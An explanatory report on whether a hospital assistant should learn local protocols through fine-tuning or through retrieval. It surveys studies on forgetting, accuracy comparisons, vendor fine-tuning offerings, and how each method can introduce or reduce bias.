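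They then invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training the model on a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training it on a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. The number of new facts therefore mattered much less than how closely they resembled old ones. They explain this by proposing that the model stores each subject as a vector, and that training on a new fact shifts the model's answer about an old subject in proportion to k_new · k_old, the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Many drug names share syllables, so new ones could plausibly interfere with old ones in the same way, but the experiment covered only places.

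Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts in two ways. The first was to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones, so this method suits a hospital that wants to teach only style. The second method trains the model for one epoch on known facts and saves a copy, then continues training on all the facts with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before and lost about 2 points of accuracy on the old ones. LoRA at various ranks did much worse, because limiting how the weights change doesn't prevent harmful changes in the output.

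The penalty and attention-only training also limited the loss of factual accuracy when the model was fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions, where the facts were incidental. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. All three improved the model's answers, but attention-only training improved them least.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of new material can make a model less accurate on facts it already knows if the new material is all of one kind. Dang and colleagues trained models on invented biographies with four kinds of fact, such as the person's university and year of birth. When every fact of one kind was new to the model and the rest were familiar, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. The damage was less severe when the training set kept some familiar facts of the same kind,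 and adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it. They trace the errors to weaker attention to the person's name in the question. The hospital's ward extension numbers would all be new to the model, so they belong in a document the assistant can search.

### Losing skills the model already had

Training can also weaken skills unrelated to the new material, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Thinking Machines measured this while building an assistant for its own staff. It trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that already followed instructions well, on internal company documents. It tested the model's knowledge of those documents and used IF-eval to check whether the model followed instructions.

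| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the knowledge score and nearly halved the instruction score. A hospital assistant trained this way would have more knowledge of the protocols but might not follow the system prompt's rules on length and style.

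A common remedy for forgetting is to mix general conversations into the training data. Thinking Machines had the original Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then mixed these conversations with the documents in several proportions. With at least 30% chat data, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. LoRA didn't prevent forgetting either, and the model learned less from the documents.

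The larger Qwen3-32B's instruction score fell even when Thinking Machines fine-tuned the model on its own answers. The company suggests that every small batch differs by chance from the model's usual output, so each update moves the model slightly away from where it began, and the shifts accumulate.

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability. Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the model trained on the documents as the student, with general chat prompts and the reverse KL loss. Because the teacher stayed fixed, training kept pulling the student back towards the same behaviour. The instruction score rose from 79% to 83%, and the knowledge score also rose, although this stage used no company documents. An institution could alternate between training on new material and distilling from the original model.

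The result comes from one small model and one company's documents, and the final version still got 59% of the questions about those documents wrong. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) supports the general approach. It reports that showing the teacher a worked demonstration of the task led to better results on new tasks and much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained ability to refuse harmful requests, so if instruction following drops, the hospital should test refusals too.

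### How faults in the examples reach the answers

Supervised fine-tuning treats every answer in the training data as correct. Suppose ten examples ask for the painkiller's limit in similar words, and nine give 3 grams while one, copied from an old reply, gives 4. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "4". If the software samples from those probabilities, one nurse in ten gets the old limit. The error is hard to notice in testing because the model usually answers correctly.

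Consistent errors are easier to detect but affect every answer. If the pharmacists who wrote the examples all left out the exception for liver disease, the model will learn to leave it out, perhaps for other drugs too. A reviewer who checks only for false statements will miss the omission, because the examples contain none. Reviewers should therefore check the examples against the list of required items they use to mark test answers.

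If the training examples have gaps, a model can learn to give a correct answer even to questions where it no longer applies. Wu, Wu and Zou took questions that the models had learned and changed the year to a future one, so the models should have declined to answer. All of them did poorly, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The training data had included no version of a question in which the learned answer was wrong. The hospital's examples should pair a question about an adult's dose with one about a child's that has a different answer.

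Fine-tuning on examples that cover only one kind of request can make a model worse at other tasks. Wu, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on safe answers to requests that a policy forbade. Its score on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 94.4 to 81.6, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 53.4 to 40.4. The policy explains part of the first drop, since putting it in the prompt without fine-tuning lowered that score to 85.2. But the prompt didn't lower the mathematics score, so the training must have caused that loss. Distillation from a teacher with the policy in its prompt, also on forbidden requests only, left the two scores at 88.8 and 54.2.

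When a tuned assistant starts making a new kind of error, staff can search the training set for answers that resemble it. They should correct any they find and retrain from the original weights, because further training of the faulty version can leave traces of the error. If they find none, the training set may lack a kind of example, or the model may have lost an ability it had before tuning.

### Who can fine-tune current models

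Whether a vendor offers fine-tuning for a model may settle the choice of method before other considerations matter. Among the largest vendors of closed models, Google was most clearly extending fine-tuning to recent models in late 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the same two months without announcing fine-tuning for any of them.

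OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new organisations in May, and on 2 July it stopped new training jobs for customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It also scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October. Microsoft also offers supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to its documentation, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains on scores instead of written answers, for GPT-5, according to a separate announcement. All three models are older than the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI recommends as replacements.

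Customers have had little access to fine-tuning for Anthropic's models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, but only through Amazon. Sagar Shankaran, founder of CallSphere, wrote that it was still the only Claude model customers could fine-tune in 2026, though Anthropic may have made other arrangements since.

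Models with published weights are the main alternative, and an institution without the hardware to train them can pay for a managed service. Google Cloud tunes open models such as Llama 3.1, Microsoft has added Qwen3 32B and Ministral-3B, and Thinking Machines' service supports a newer Qwen model with 9 billion weights. Published weights also give the institution more choice of method, because a closed vendor's customers can use only the training methods the vendor offers. For example, distillation with the losses above needs the teacher's probabilities for every token, which anyone running an open model can compute.

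## Which method gives more accurate answers

In most direct comparisons on facts the model had never seen, retrieval gave the right answer more often than fine-tuning. Two experiments from 2026 were exceptions. In one, fine-tuning did clearly better on questions about recent news. In the other, retrieval made almost no difference to scores on a medical exam. The design of the tests explains much of both results.

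### The first comparisons

In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues compared retrieval with continued pretraining, which trains a model on plain documents. They used three models with 7 billion weights each (Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2) and Wikipedia articles on five subjects, including anatomy and prehistory. They tested each model on each subject twice, with and without worked examples in the prompt, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Retrieval beat continued pretraining in 28 of these 30 comparisons. On average, retrieval raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while continued pretraining raised it by 1.5.

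The models' original training data probably included much of this material. To test new facts, the researchers had GPT-4 write 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after that data ended. Mistral scored 48.1% on its own, 50.4% after training on articles about the events and 87.5% with retrieval. Adding ten paraphrases of every passage to the training articles raised the score after training to 58.8%, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. Training on the original articles alone lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With retrieval, all three models were also less accurate after training than before.

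This test favored retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the index. The published retrieval scores on the exam subjects are also slightly inflated, because they come from whichever number of retrieved passages scored best. But many of the hospital's questions are like the news questions, in that a single passage contains the answer, such as a dose limit, and the search only has to find that passage.

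Continued pretraining is the weaker way to teach facts, so the comparison did not show how well supervised fine-tuning would do. Gupta, Shirgaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, tested it on agriculture, using questions and answers generated from documents. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and retrieval added another 5. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model used information about other regions to answer questions about a particular one, and the similarity of its answers to the reference answers rose from 47% to 72%. GPT-4 was one of the models tested and also graded the answers.

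### A clear win for fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for fine-tuning. The study used more than 10,000 four-option questions about events in the United States in 2024, designed to require combining several facts. Llama2-7B-Instruct scored 33% alone, 39% after continued pretraining, 75% with retrieval and 88% after supervised fine-tuning. The methods ranked in the same order for two other models with about 7 billion weights.

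The training questions were closely related to the test questions. The researchers cut the articles into short passages and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two questions about every passage. They trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so a tuned model had usually practised on the same passages it was tested on. A hospital could reproduce this only by writing training examples for every passage in its documents and updating them whenever a document changed.

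The tuned models also produced their answers differently. Yang and colleagues added a classifier to them, which uses the question and its options to score each answer letter. Twenty epochs of training raised the correct letter's score. The untuned models had no such training and, with or without retrieval, answered with the letter they gave the highest probability of coming next in the text.

A classifier can learn to recognise right options without learning anything about the events. For example, a language model that writes test questions may tend to make the right option longer or more specific than the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can mix knowledge with shortcuts like this. Researchers could measure the effect by showing the classifier the options without the question, or by testing it on events that its training set didn't cover.

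The second test, on general science, gives some reason to suspect that the multiple-choice format affected the scores. The untuned models scored only 34% to 46%, although their pretraining data probably covered much of the science. Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores to between 78% and 87%, compared with 60% to 76% for retrieval. In any case, the hospital can't use a classifier that only picks a letter, because a nurse who asks about a dose doesn't supply four options.

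### When the models write their own answers

Two other research groups also trained models on questions from the same documents as the test questions, but had every model write its answer. In both cases, retrieval beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Kujanpää and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with distillation from a teacher model that had the document in its prompt. They used four collections of about 200 documents each, taken from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Each collection had 1,000 test questions, and the models trained on 30 generated questions for every test question. A language model marked the answers, and a manual check found that about 2% of its marks were clearly wrong. The table gives average scores over the four collections.

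| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no documents | 22.5% | 31.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.5% | 81.8% |
| Distillation | 79.2% | 87.7% |
| Untuned, with retrieval | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with retrieval | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Distillation, with retrieval | 88.0% | 91.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the smaller model almost 4 points worse at using retrieved passages, but did not make the larger model worse. Distillation was nearly as accurate as retrieval, and became slightly more accurate with more training questions. After this longer training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 90.5% without documents, compared with 89.2% for the untuned version with retrieval. A model trained on a small collection can therefore answer about as accurately as one that retrieves passages from it.

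Training takes much more work, though. Even the shorter training took 24 hours on one processor for the 8-billion-weight model, and someone would have to retrain the model when a document changed. Training also caused some forgetting. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same Llama model scored 38.3% before training, 31.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.0% after the shorter distillation. It scored 37.9% after the longer distillation, which included general instructions to limit this loss.

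At the carmaker BMW, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on larger models in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion weights, on questions about car manuals. The training set had almost 14,000 questions, or more than six for each section of the manuals. Retrieval still consistently beat fine-tuning, and with it the open Llama models did as well as the commercial GPT models.

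Fine-tuning did teach the models the form of the answers. GPT-4o's average answer shrank from 166 tokens to 26, much closer to the reference answers' average of 15. But BMW's tuned models had fewer chances to memorise the facts than those in the other experiments. The GPT models trained for one epoch and the Llama models for two, while Kujanpää's trained for five to ten and Yang's for 20. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and marked the answers, so the results depend heavily on its judgment.

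Sturm and colleagues also put a price on wrong answers. Let S be the share of answers that are right, G the cost of generating one, V the cost of having someone check it, and H the cost of a person doing the task without the assistant. After a wrong answer, the user either tries again, with probability R, or does the task by hand. The expected cost C of getting a right answer is then

C = G + V + (1 − S)(R × C + (1 − R) × H)

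and C is lower than H only if S is greater than (G + V)/H. With H at $1 and V at 10 cents, the assistant saves money if slightly more than a tenth of its answers are right. On a second set of questions, about vehicle faults, an untuned model cost $1.43 per question, so it must have fallen below even that threshold. The fault reports are full of part numbers and internal abbreviations that a public model has had little chance to learn. For a hospital the threshold would be far too low, because the formula assumes that the person checking catches every error.

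### A medical exam on which retrieval didn't help

Buskila tested two versions of Google's Gemma 3, each with 4 billion weights. One was the general model, and the other was MedGemma, which had further training on medical material. Both answered 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval. MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval. The gain from medical training was statistically significant, but neither change from retrieval was.

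These averages understate how much the passages affected the answers, because the corrections and new errors largely cancelled out. Retrieval changed whether the answer was right on more than a fifth of the questions. It corrected 156 of the general model's answers and spoiled 145 others. For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and spoiled 148. The models gave the same answer on repeated runs about 99% of the time, so random variation explains little of this.

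The choice of documents is one likely reason. Buskila built the corpus from the explanations attached to a different set of medical exam questions, so that it wouldn't give away answers. These explanations cover many subjects, but they aren't an authoritative reference and weren't written to answer the test questions. The search query also included all four answer options, so the search could return a passage about a wrong option as easily as one about the right option. It found at least one sufficiently similar passage 96% of the time, but a similar passage may not contain the information needed to answer the question.

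The questions were also hard to answer by looking something up. They typically describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step, so the model has to weigh several findings. An accurate passage about one disease may not be enough to answer the question. Buskila adds that a small model may struggle to use three passages while working out an answer, and that MedGemma had probably already learned much of what the passages contained.

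The experiment supports choosing a medical model over a general one of the same small size for clinical reasoning. A hospital shouldn't expect a similar gain from fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of its own, because MedGemma had much more medical training than that. The exam also had no questions about an individual hospital's rules.

### Questions that need several documents

Retrieval can also fail to help much when the search finds only part of what a question needs. In *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, Lovin (2025) describes an assistant for international sustainability reporting standards, which set different requirements for different industries. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and the multiple-choice questions had five options.

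| Version | Questions about one industry | Questions across industries |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no documents | 46% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned | 49% | 52% |
| Untuned, with retrieval | 81% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 84% | 53% |

Retrieval added 35 points on questions about one industry and only 5 on questions that covered more than one. Lovin found that many of the retrieved passages came from the wrong industries. For a question about cars and airlines, for example, the search also returned passages on car parts and air freight.

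Better preparation of the documents helped much more than fine-tuning. When Lovin split them at their headings and kept tables whole, the untuned model's score on the cross-industry questions rose from 53% to 69%. In the most accurate version, GPT-4o mini selected text from the complete standards of the relevant industries and passed it to the tuned model, which scored 93% on questions about one industry and 80% on cross-industry questions. Because this version also received the source text, its scores don't show that fine-tuning can replace documents.

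The small gain from adding fine-tuning to retrieval may be chance. The exact scores were 80.65% and 83.87%, which match 25 and 26 right answers out of 31, so the difference could be a single question. Lovin also took the training questions from the same dataset as the test questions, which should have favoured the tuned model.

### Repeating a fact and using it

*FineTuneBench*, the test of commercial fine-tuning services by Wu and colleagues, did not test retrieval, so its results don't show which method is more accurate. But one of its training examples is close to the hospital's situation. US guidance had raised the age for routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV from 60 to 75. After training on this change, GPT-4o gave 75 when asked for the age threshold. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine and gave the threshold as 60.

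A hospital assistant could fail in the same way after training on the new dose limit. It might answer "3 grams" when a nurse asks for the daily limit, but approve a prescription for eight 500-milligram tablets a day, which is 4 grams. With retrieval, the prompt can include the current limit in both cases, if the search finds the dosing page each time.

GPT-4o mini applied what it had learned better than the larger GPT-4o. Both had memorised the original questions about recent news perfectly, but GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the reworded versions correctly and GPT-4o only 56%. On short patient cases about changed medical guidance, GPT-4o mini scored 54% and GPT-4o 30%.

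Fine-tuning is easier when the model has already learned the facts but tends to leave them out. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that tuned models recalled 22 to 25 percentage points more of the relevant facts in their advice to farmers. It suggests that part of this gain came from knowledge the models already had, citing research that models hold about 40% more facts than ordinary prompts bring out. But precision, which falls when an answer includes incorrect facts, dropped by 11 points for GPT-4o mini. A hospital may not be better off with an assistant that mentions more of the relevant warnings but also makes more mistakes.

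### Why the results disagree

The next table shows how many percentage points each method added to the score of the untuned model without documents.

| Experiment | Facts tested | How the models answered | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia, exam subjects, average | Mostly known | Options | +6 | +1.5 |
| Ovadia, 2023 events, Mistral | New | Options | +39 | +2, or +11 with paraphrases |
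| Yang, 2024 events, Llama2-7B-Instruct | New | Options, with a classifier after supervised fine-tuning | +43 | +56 |
| Kujanpää, four collections, Qwen2.5-14B | Mostly new | Written answers | +58 | +50, or +56 with distillation |
| Lovin, one industry, Llama 3.1 8B | Specialised | Options | +35 | +3 |
| Buskila, medical exam, 4B models | Mostly known, with reasoning | Options | +1 | +7 |

Retrieval helped most when the model lacked the facts and the search could find them. It helped least on the general exam subjects and the medical exam, where the models already knew more of the material or had to reason from it. In the experiment by Kujanpää and colleagues, a model with only 3 billion weights gained 64 points from retrieval, so a small model's difficulty using retrieved passages can't fully explain the medical result. The corpus and the type of question are more likely causes.

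The gain from fine-tuning depended heavily on the training data. Mistral learned almost nothing about the 2023 events from plain articles, and paraphrases helped somewhat. Qwen2.5-14B, which had 30 training questions for every test question, learned far more. Training on raw documents can even make a model worse. In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a model fine-tuned on unstructured technical text scored 5.6% for accuracy, against 94.4% for the original. The two figures add up to 100%, so they are probably the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each model won.

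Test format probably explains much of the difference between Yang's results and Kujanpää's. Both groups trained on questions from the same documents as the test questions. Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 points when the tuned model could use a classifier, and lost by 8 when it had to write an answer. Yang's questions required combining facts, which may also have hurt retrieval because a search can easily find one fact and miss another.

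Most of these comparisons change several things at once, since the tuned model learns from one set of texts and the retrieval system searches another. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by putting the retrieved documents into the model's weights instead of the prompt. This didn't consistently beat ordinary retrieval, and doing both gave the best results. The analysis suggests that the weight change conveyed a document's general meaning but was less useful for piecing together specific evidence. Having the documents in the prompt therefore suits the hospital, because a dosing question usually depends on an exact number and its exceptions.

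### Larger and newer models

Few published comparisons use large models, partly because access to fine-tuning for closed models is limited. None of the comparisons above includes a leading model of late 2026. The largest models are those tested at BMW, which date from 2024.

Some of these results will probably carry over to newer models better than others. Newer models know more public facts, so both methods have less to add on general subjects. Ovadia and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 was already close to perfect on some MMLU subjects. MedGemma's 7-point advantage is also a poor guide for a hospital that can use a leading general model, because GPT-4 could already pass exams of that kind in 2023.

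The case for retrieving new local facts depends much less on the model's age or size. A model can't have learned about a change that the pharmacy committee makes after the model's training ends, however much public text it was trained on. A better model should also make fewer mistakes when it reads the new dosing page. It might learn the change more reliably from fine-tuning, but the hospital would still have to write the examples and run the training before the new limit took effect.

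## What each method does to bias

An assistant can be accurate on average and still treat some groups worse than others. Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three such problems, and an experiment on one may provide little evidence about the others.

### Three problems called bias

A stereotyped association is an assumption about a person based only on the group they belong to. Suppose a manager tells the hospital's assistant that a man and a woman from one ward have called in sick, and asks which of them is the nurse. The assistant can't know, so if it picks the woman it is relying on a stereotype. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, consists of questions like this, each with two people and an "unknown" option. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, score the answers with

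bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

On BBQ, a model that gives 12 stereotyped answers, 4 counter-stereotyped ones and 84 "unknowns" has a bias score of 8 out of 100. BBQ also includes versions of its questions in which the text gives the answer, to catch models that answer "unknown" to everything.

An assistant may also give different answers for different groups, such as rating a patient's chest pain as less urgent when the notes mention an interpreter. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests for this by adding one phrase at a time to a case, such as needing an interpreter or lacking insurance, while keeping the symptoms and vital signs the same. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changes only the patient's pronouns and compares the reasoning as well as the answers, because two similar answers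 can rest on different factors or guidelines.

The last problem is a one-sided choice of sources or viewpoints. Asked to suggest a notable surgeon for a staff talk, the assistant might name a man every time. Each suggestion would be a good one, so the bias shows only over many questions. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measure it as

b = average of (b₁ − b₂)

where b₁ is 1 if an answer favours one group and b₂ is 1 if it favours the other. The result runs from −1 to 1. Zero is a sensible target only when both choices are equally good. If the evidence clearly favours one treatment, an assistant that mostly cites studies supporting it is doing its job.

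### From the documents to the answer

A retrieval system can pick up bias from the documents, the search or the model. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They wrote 220 questions, such as who had an impact as a philosopher, and offered a man and a woman who both fitted. About three quarters of the biographies in the corpus were of men, a score of −0.49 on a scale where 0 is balanced and −1 means always men. The search made the imbalance worse by ranking a man's biography first 90% of the time (−0.8). Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.07 on its own, but with the top result in its prompt it scored −0.8, the same as the search.

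When the prompt contains several passages, their order matters too. Zhao and colleagues found that a weighted sum predicts the bias of the answers fairly well:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

R is the bias of the answers, and E₁ to Eₖ are the biases of the passages placed in positions 1 to k. L is approximately the model's own bias, and each weight w is how strongly the model follows the passage in the corresponding position. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and L is −0.1. If the passage placed first is always about a man and the other two positions are balanced, R is −0.5. If the passage about a man always comes last instead, R is −0.2.

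The weights differ between models. Llama followed the early passages most, while Qwen 2.5 7B followed the later ones more on the gender questions. Each position mattered less as the number of passages grew. The prediction was usually close, but poor for Gemma 2 9B on the gender questions with five passages, possibly because that model often refused to answer. A hospital that replaces its model would have to estimate the weights again.

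Zhang and colleagues changed only the content of the corpus. They collected 64,142 sentences in pairs, with one sentence stating a stereotype ("women don't know how to drive") and the other reversing it. When the system searched only the stereotypes, gender bias rose in all 16 models. On ambiguous questions, the bias score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B rose from −0.5 to 12.2 points, and that of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini rose from 2.1 to 9.7. Searching only the reversed sentences lowered the score for 13 of the 16 models.

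The number of stereotypes among the retrieved passages was a poor predictor of bias. With the mixed corpus, keyword search returned fewer stereotypes than one of the embedding searches (46% against 59%), but GPT-3.5's bias was higher with keyword search (17.4 points against 9.8).

The documents had much less effect when the question contained the information needed to answer it. The risk of bias is therefore greatest when the question lacks that information, which is also when models tend to invent facts. Instructing the model to say what the passages don't cover may help with both problems, though these experiments didn't test it.

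A hospital protocol is more likely to contain an old race adjustment in a dosing or kidney-function formula than a stereotype as blunt as those in Zhang's sentences. *MEDEQUALQA* cites an audit that found language models repeating race-based medical practices. Even if the vendor had trained the model to avoid such a practice, retrieval could bring it back, because the assistant is instructed to follow the retrieved page.

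### Why studies of retrieval disagree

*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval made models less fair even when every document in the corpus was fair. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found that retrieval generally reduced bias. The two studies used different documents, models and scores.

Hu and colleagues tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They built the corpus from the tests, using 80% of the items as documents and the rest as questions. For BBQ, each fair document described a scene that made clear who did what, and included the correct answer. With a corpus of fair documents, the GPT models became less fair in most of BBQ's categories, including age and gender. They chose "unknown" less often and gave a biased answer more often. Hu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text made the models more confident. The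 design may also have contributed to the drop in fairness, since a model that retrieves a very similar scene with a definite answer may copy that answer.

In another test, the models predicted from a student's record whether the student read well. All four treated boys and girls less equally when they retrieved other students' records than without retrieval. Such records can contain a real difference between the average scores of boys and girls, and a model that applies these averages to individuals will be unfair to some students.

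Parihar and Cheng used ordinary text instead. Their system searched Wikipedia articles or a sample of web pages and put five passages of about 250 words in the prompt. Llama-3-8B then filled a gap in a sentence with either a stereotyped word s or an anti-stereotyped word a. The score for each sentence was

max(0, log P(s) − log P(a))

The average score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web pages. If the score uses natural logarithms, the stereotyped word in a sentence that scores 2.72 is about 15 times as likely as the other word. The average fell for nine of ten kinds of bias but rose for stereotypes about social class.

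When Parihar and Cheng also asked the model to reason step by step, the score rose to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web pages. Reasoning without retrieval left the score almost unchanged at 2.77, so the increase came from the combination. They suggest that writing out reasons leads the model to justify stereotyped choices. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the finding is worth checking in them, but prompting a small 2024 model to reason is different from training a model to do it.

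These results come from single runs, so they don't show how much of each change was due to chance. The score also counts every anti-stereotyped choice as zero, however strong, so a model that moved from one prejudice to the opposite one would appear to have improved. And because the test compares only two words, it can't detect the loss of "unknown" answers that Hu and colleagues found. On the same test, the score for another model, Mistral-7B, rose slightly with retrieval, from 1.41 to 1.47 and 1.56.

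| Experiment | Documents | Form of the test | Bias with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Fair items from the same benchmark | BBQ, with "unknown" as an option | Rose in most categories |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sentences stating stereotypes | BBQ, with "unknown" as an option | Rose for all 16 models |
| Parihar and Cheng | Wikipedia and web pages | Choice of two words | Fell for Llama, rose slightly for Mistral |
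| Zhao and colleagues, gender | Biographies, mostly of men | Choice of two people | Rose for all four models |
| Zhao and colleagues, politics | Equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements | Choice of two views | Fell for two models, rose for two |

Zhao and colleagues' explanation, that retrieval pulls answers towards the balance of the retrieved passages, fits most of these results. On this account, retrieval reduces bias when the model is more one-sided than the passages and increases it when the passages are more one-sided. On political questions, Llama leaned strongly liberal on its own (−0.72), and retrieval from a balanced corpus reduced the lean to −0.30.

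Refusals count as zero bias, so a model that refuses most questions can score close to zero even if its answers are one-sided. Without retrieval, Gemma refused 89% of 200 political questions and scored −0.10, and the figures imply that it chose the liberal view in 21 of the 22 it answered. With one retrieved passage, it answered 169, chose the liberal view in 101, and scored −0.165. Its answers were much more balanced, but the score moved further from zero because it answered many more questions. A hospital should therefore report how many questions the assistant answered alongside any bias score.

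### Correcting bias in the search

One remedy is to rerank the passages for balance. Zhao and colleagues' method, FARO, gives each passage an adjusted score for each position p in the prompt:

adjusted score = relevance − (μ/n) × w_p × a

Here n is the number of questions, w_p is the weight of the position, and a is +1 for a passage about a woman and −1 for one about a man. The setting μ controls how strongly the method corrects the balance. If μ/n is −0.1 and w_p is 0.5, a woman's biography with a relevance of 0.80 gets an adjusted score of 0.85, and a man's with a relevance of 0.83 gets 0.78. The software tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero.

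When Zhao and colleagues ran the models on these selections, the actual bias was within 0.1 of zero in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and number of passages. For Llama with three passages on the gender questions, the bias shrank from −0.76 to −0.08. The selected passages were somewhat less relevant, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is the most relevant set available. Relevance dropped more on the gender questions than on most of the political ones, because the corpus had fewer good passages about women.

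Kim and colleagues instead retrained the search's embedding model. They trained 120 versions of a small embedding model (109 million weights) to prefer passages about women or passages with conservative views. The bias of the answers changed in proportion to the bias of the search, so they could choose a version that brought the answers' bias to zero. This worked even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The best version for that model was biased towards women (0.32), which offset the language model's bias towards men. The versions chosen for the gender questions were about as good at general search as the original.

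The method offsets the language model's bias with an opposing bias in the search, so the right search bias depends on the model. On political questions, the best value was 0.53 for Mistral 7B, 0.04 for the largest Llama and −0.22 for Gemma 2 27B. If the hospital changed its language model but kept the same search, the correction could introduce a new bias. Kim and colleagues tested the method with only one retrieved passage and two groups at a time.

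*Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counters stereotypes by adding text to the prompt. The system searches a library of biased statements for those closest to the user's question. It swaps the group named in each, so that a statement about women becomes one about men, and gives the model the results as context. A reranker favours passages that are relevant to the question and unlike the biased originals. On a test of gender stereotypes where 50 is neutral, Llama-3-8B scored 57.7 on its own, 58.9 with ordinary retrieval and 53.9 with this method.

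Chu and colleagues tuned the reranker on questions from the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. On a model with 175 billion weights, three of their five measures of bias improved and two got worse, one rising from 79% to 97%. Some of their examples replace a stereotype with its opposite. Given the sentence "My mother came into the house", the original model continued with cooking and cleaning, and the corrected one had her drinking beer and playing pool. This improves the average, but neither continuation has any basis in the sentence.

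A simpler remedy is to have another model summarise the passages in neutral language before the main model receives them. This reduced bias more than the other three changes to retrieval that Hu and colleagues tried. In Zhang's experiment with stereotyped documents, it lowered GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 6.4 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 24.0 to 18.3. Adding worked examples of unbiased answers to the prompt was less reliable, and raised GPT-3.5's score to 25.2. However, a summary of a dosing page might leave out the exception for liver disease.

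These methods suit questions with several good answers, such as suggestions for a speaker or a reading list. None of them should be used to choose which dosing page the assistant uses. For protocols, it is safer to have someone correct the biased page and search other documents for similar faults. Hu and colleagues found that cleaning up the documents on one subject wasn't enough. With GPT-4o, unfair documents about nationality made answers to some questions involving race less fair, even though the documents on those questions were fair.

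### Bias learned from training examples

Fine-tuning can teach a model the habits of the people who wrote its training examples, even when no single example is biased. Suppose the pharmacists' examples about strong painkillers warn of addiction more often when the patient is young. Each warning may be reasonable, and a reviewer reading one example at a time would approve it. But training on these examples makes the model more likely to give the warning whenever the patient is young, including in cases where the pharmacists would have left it out.

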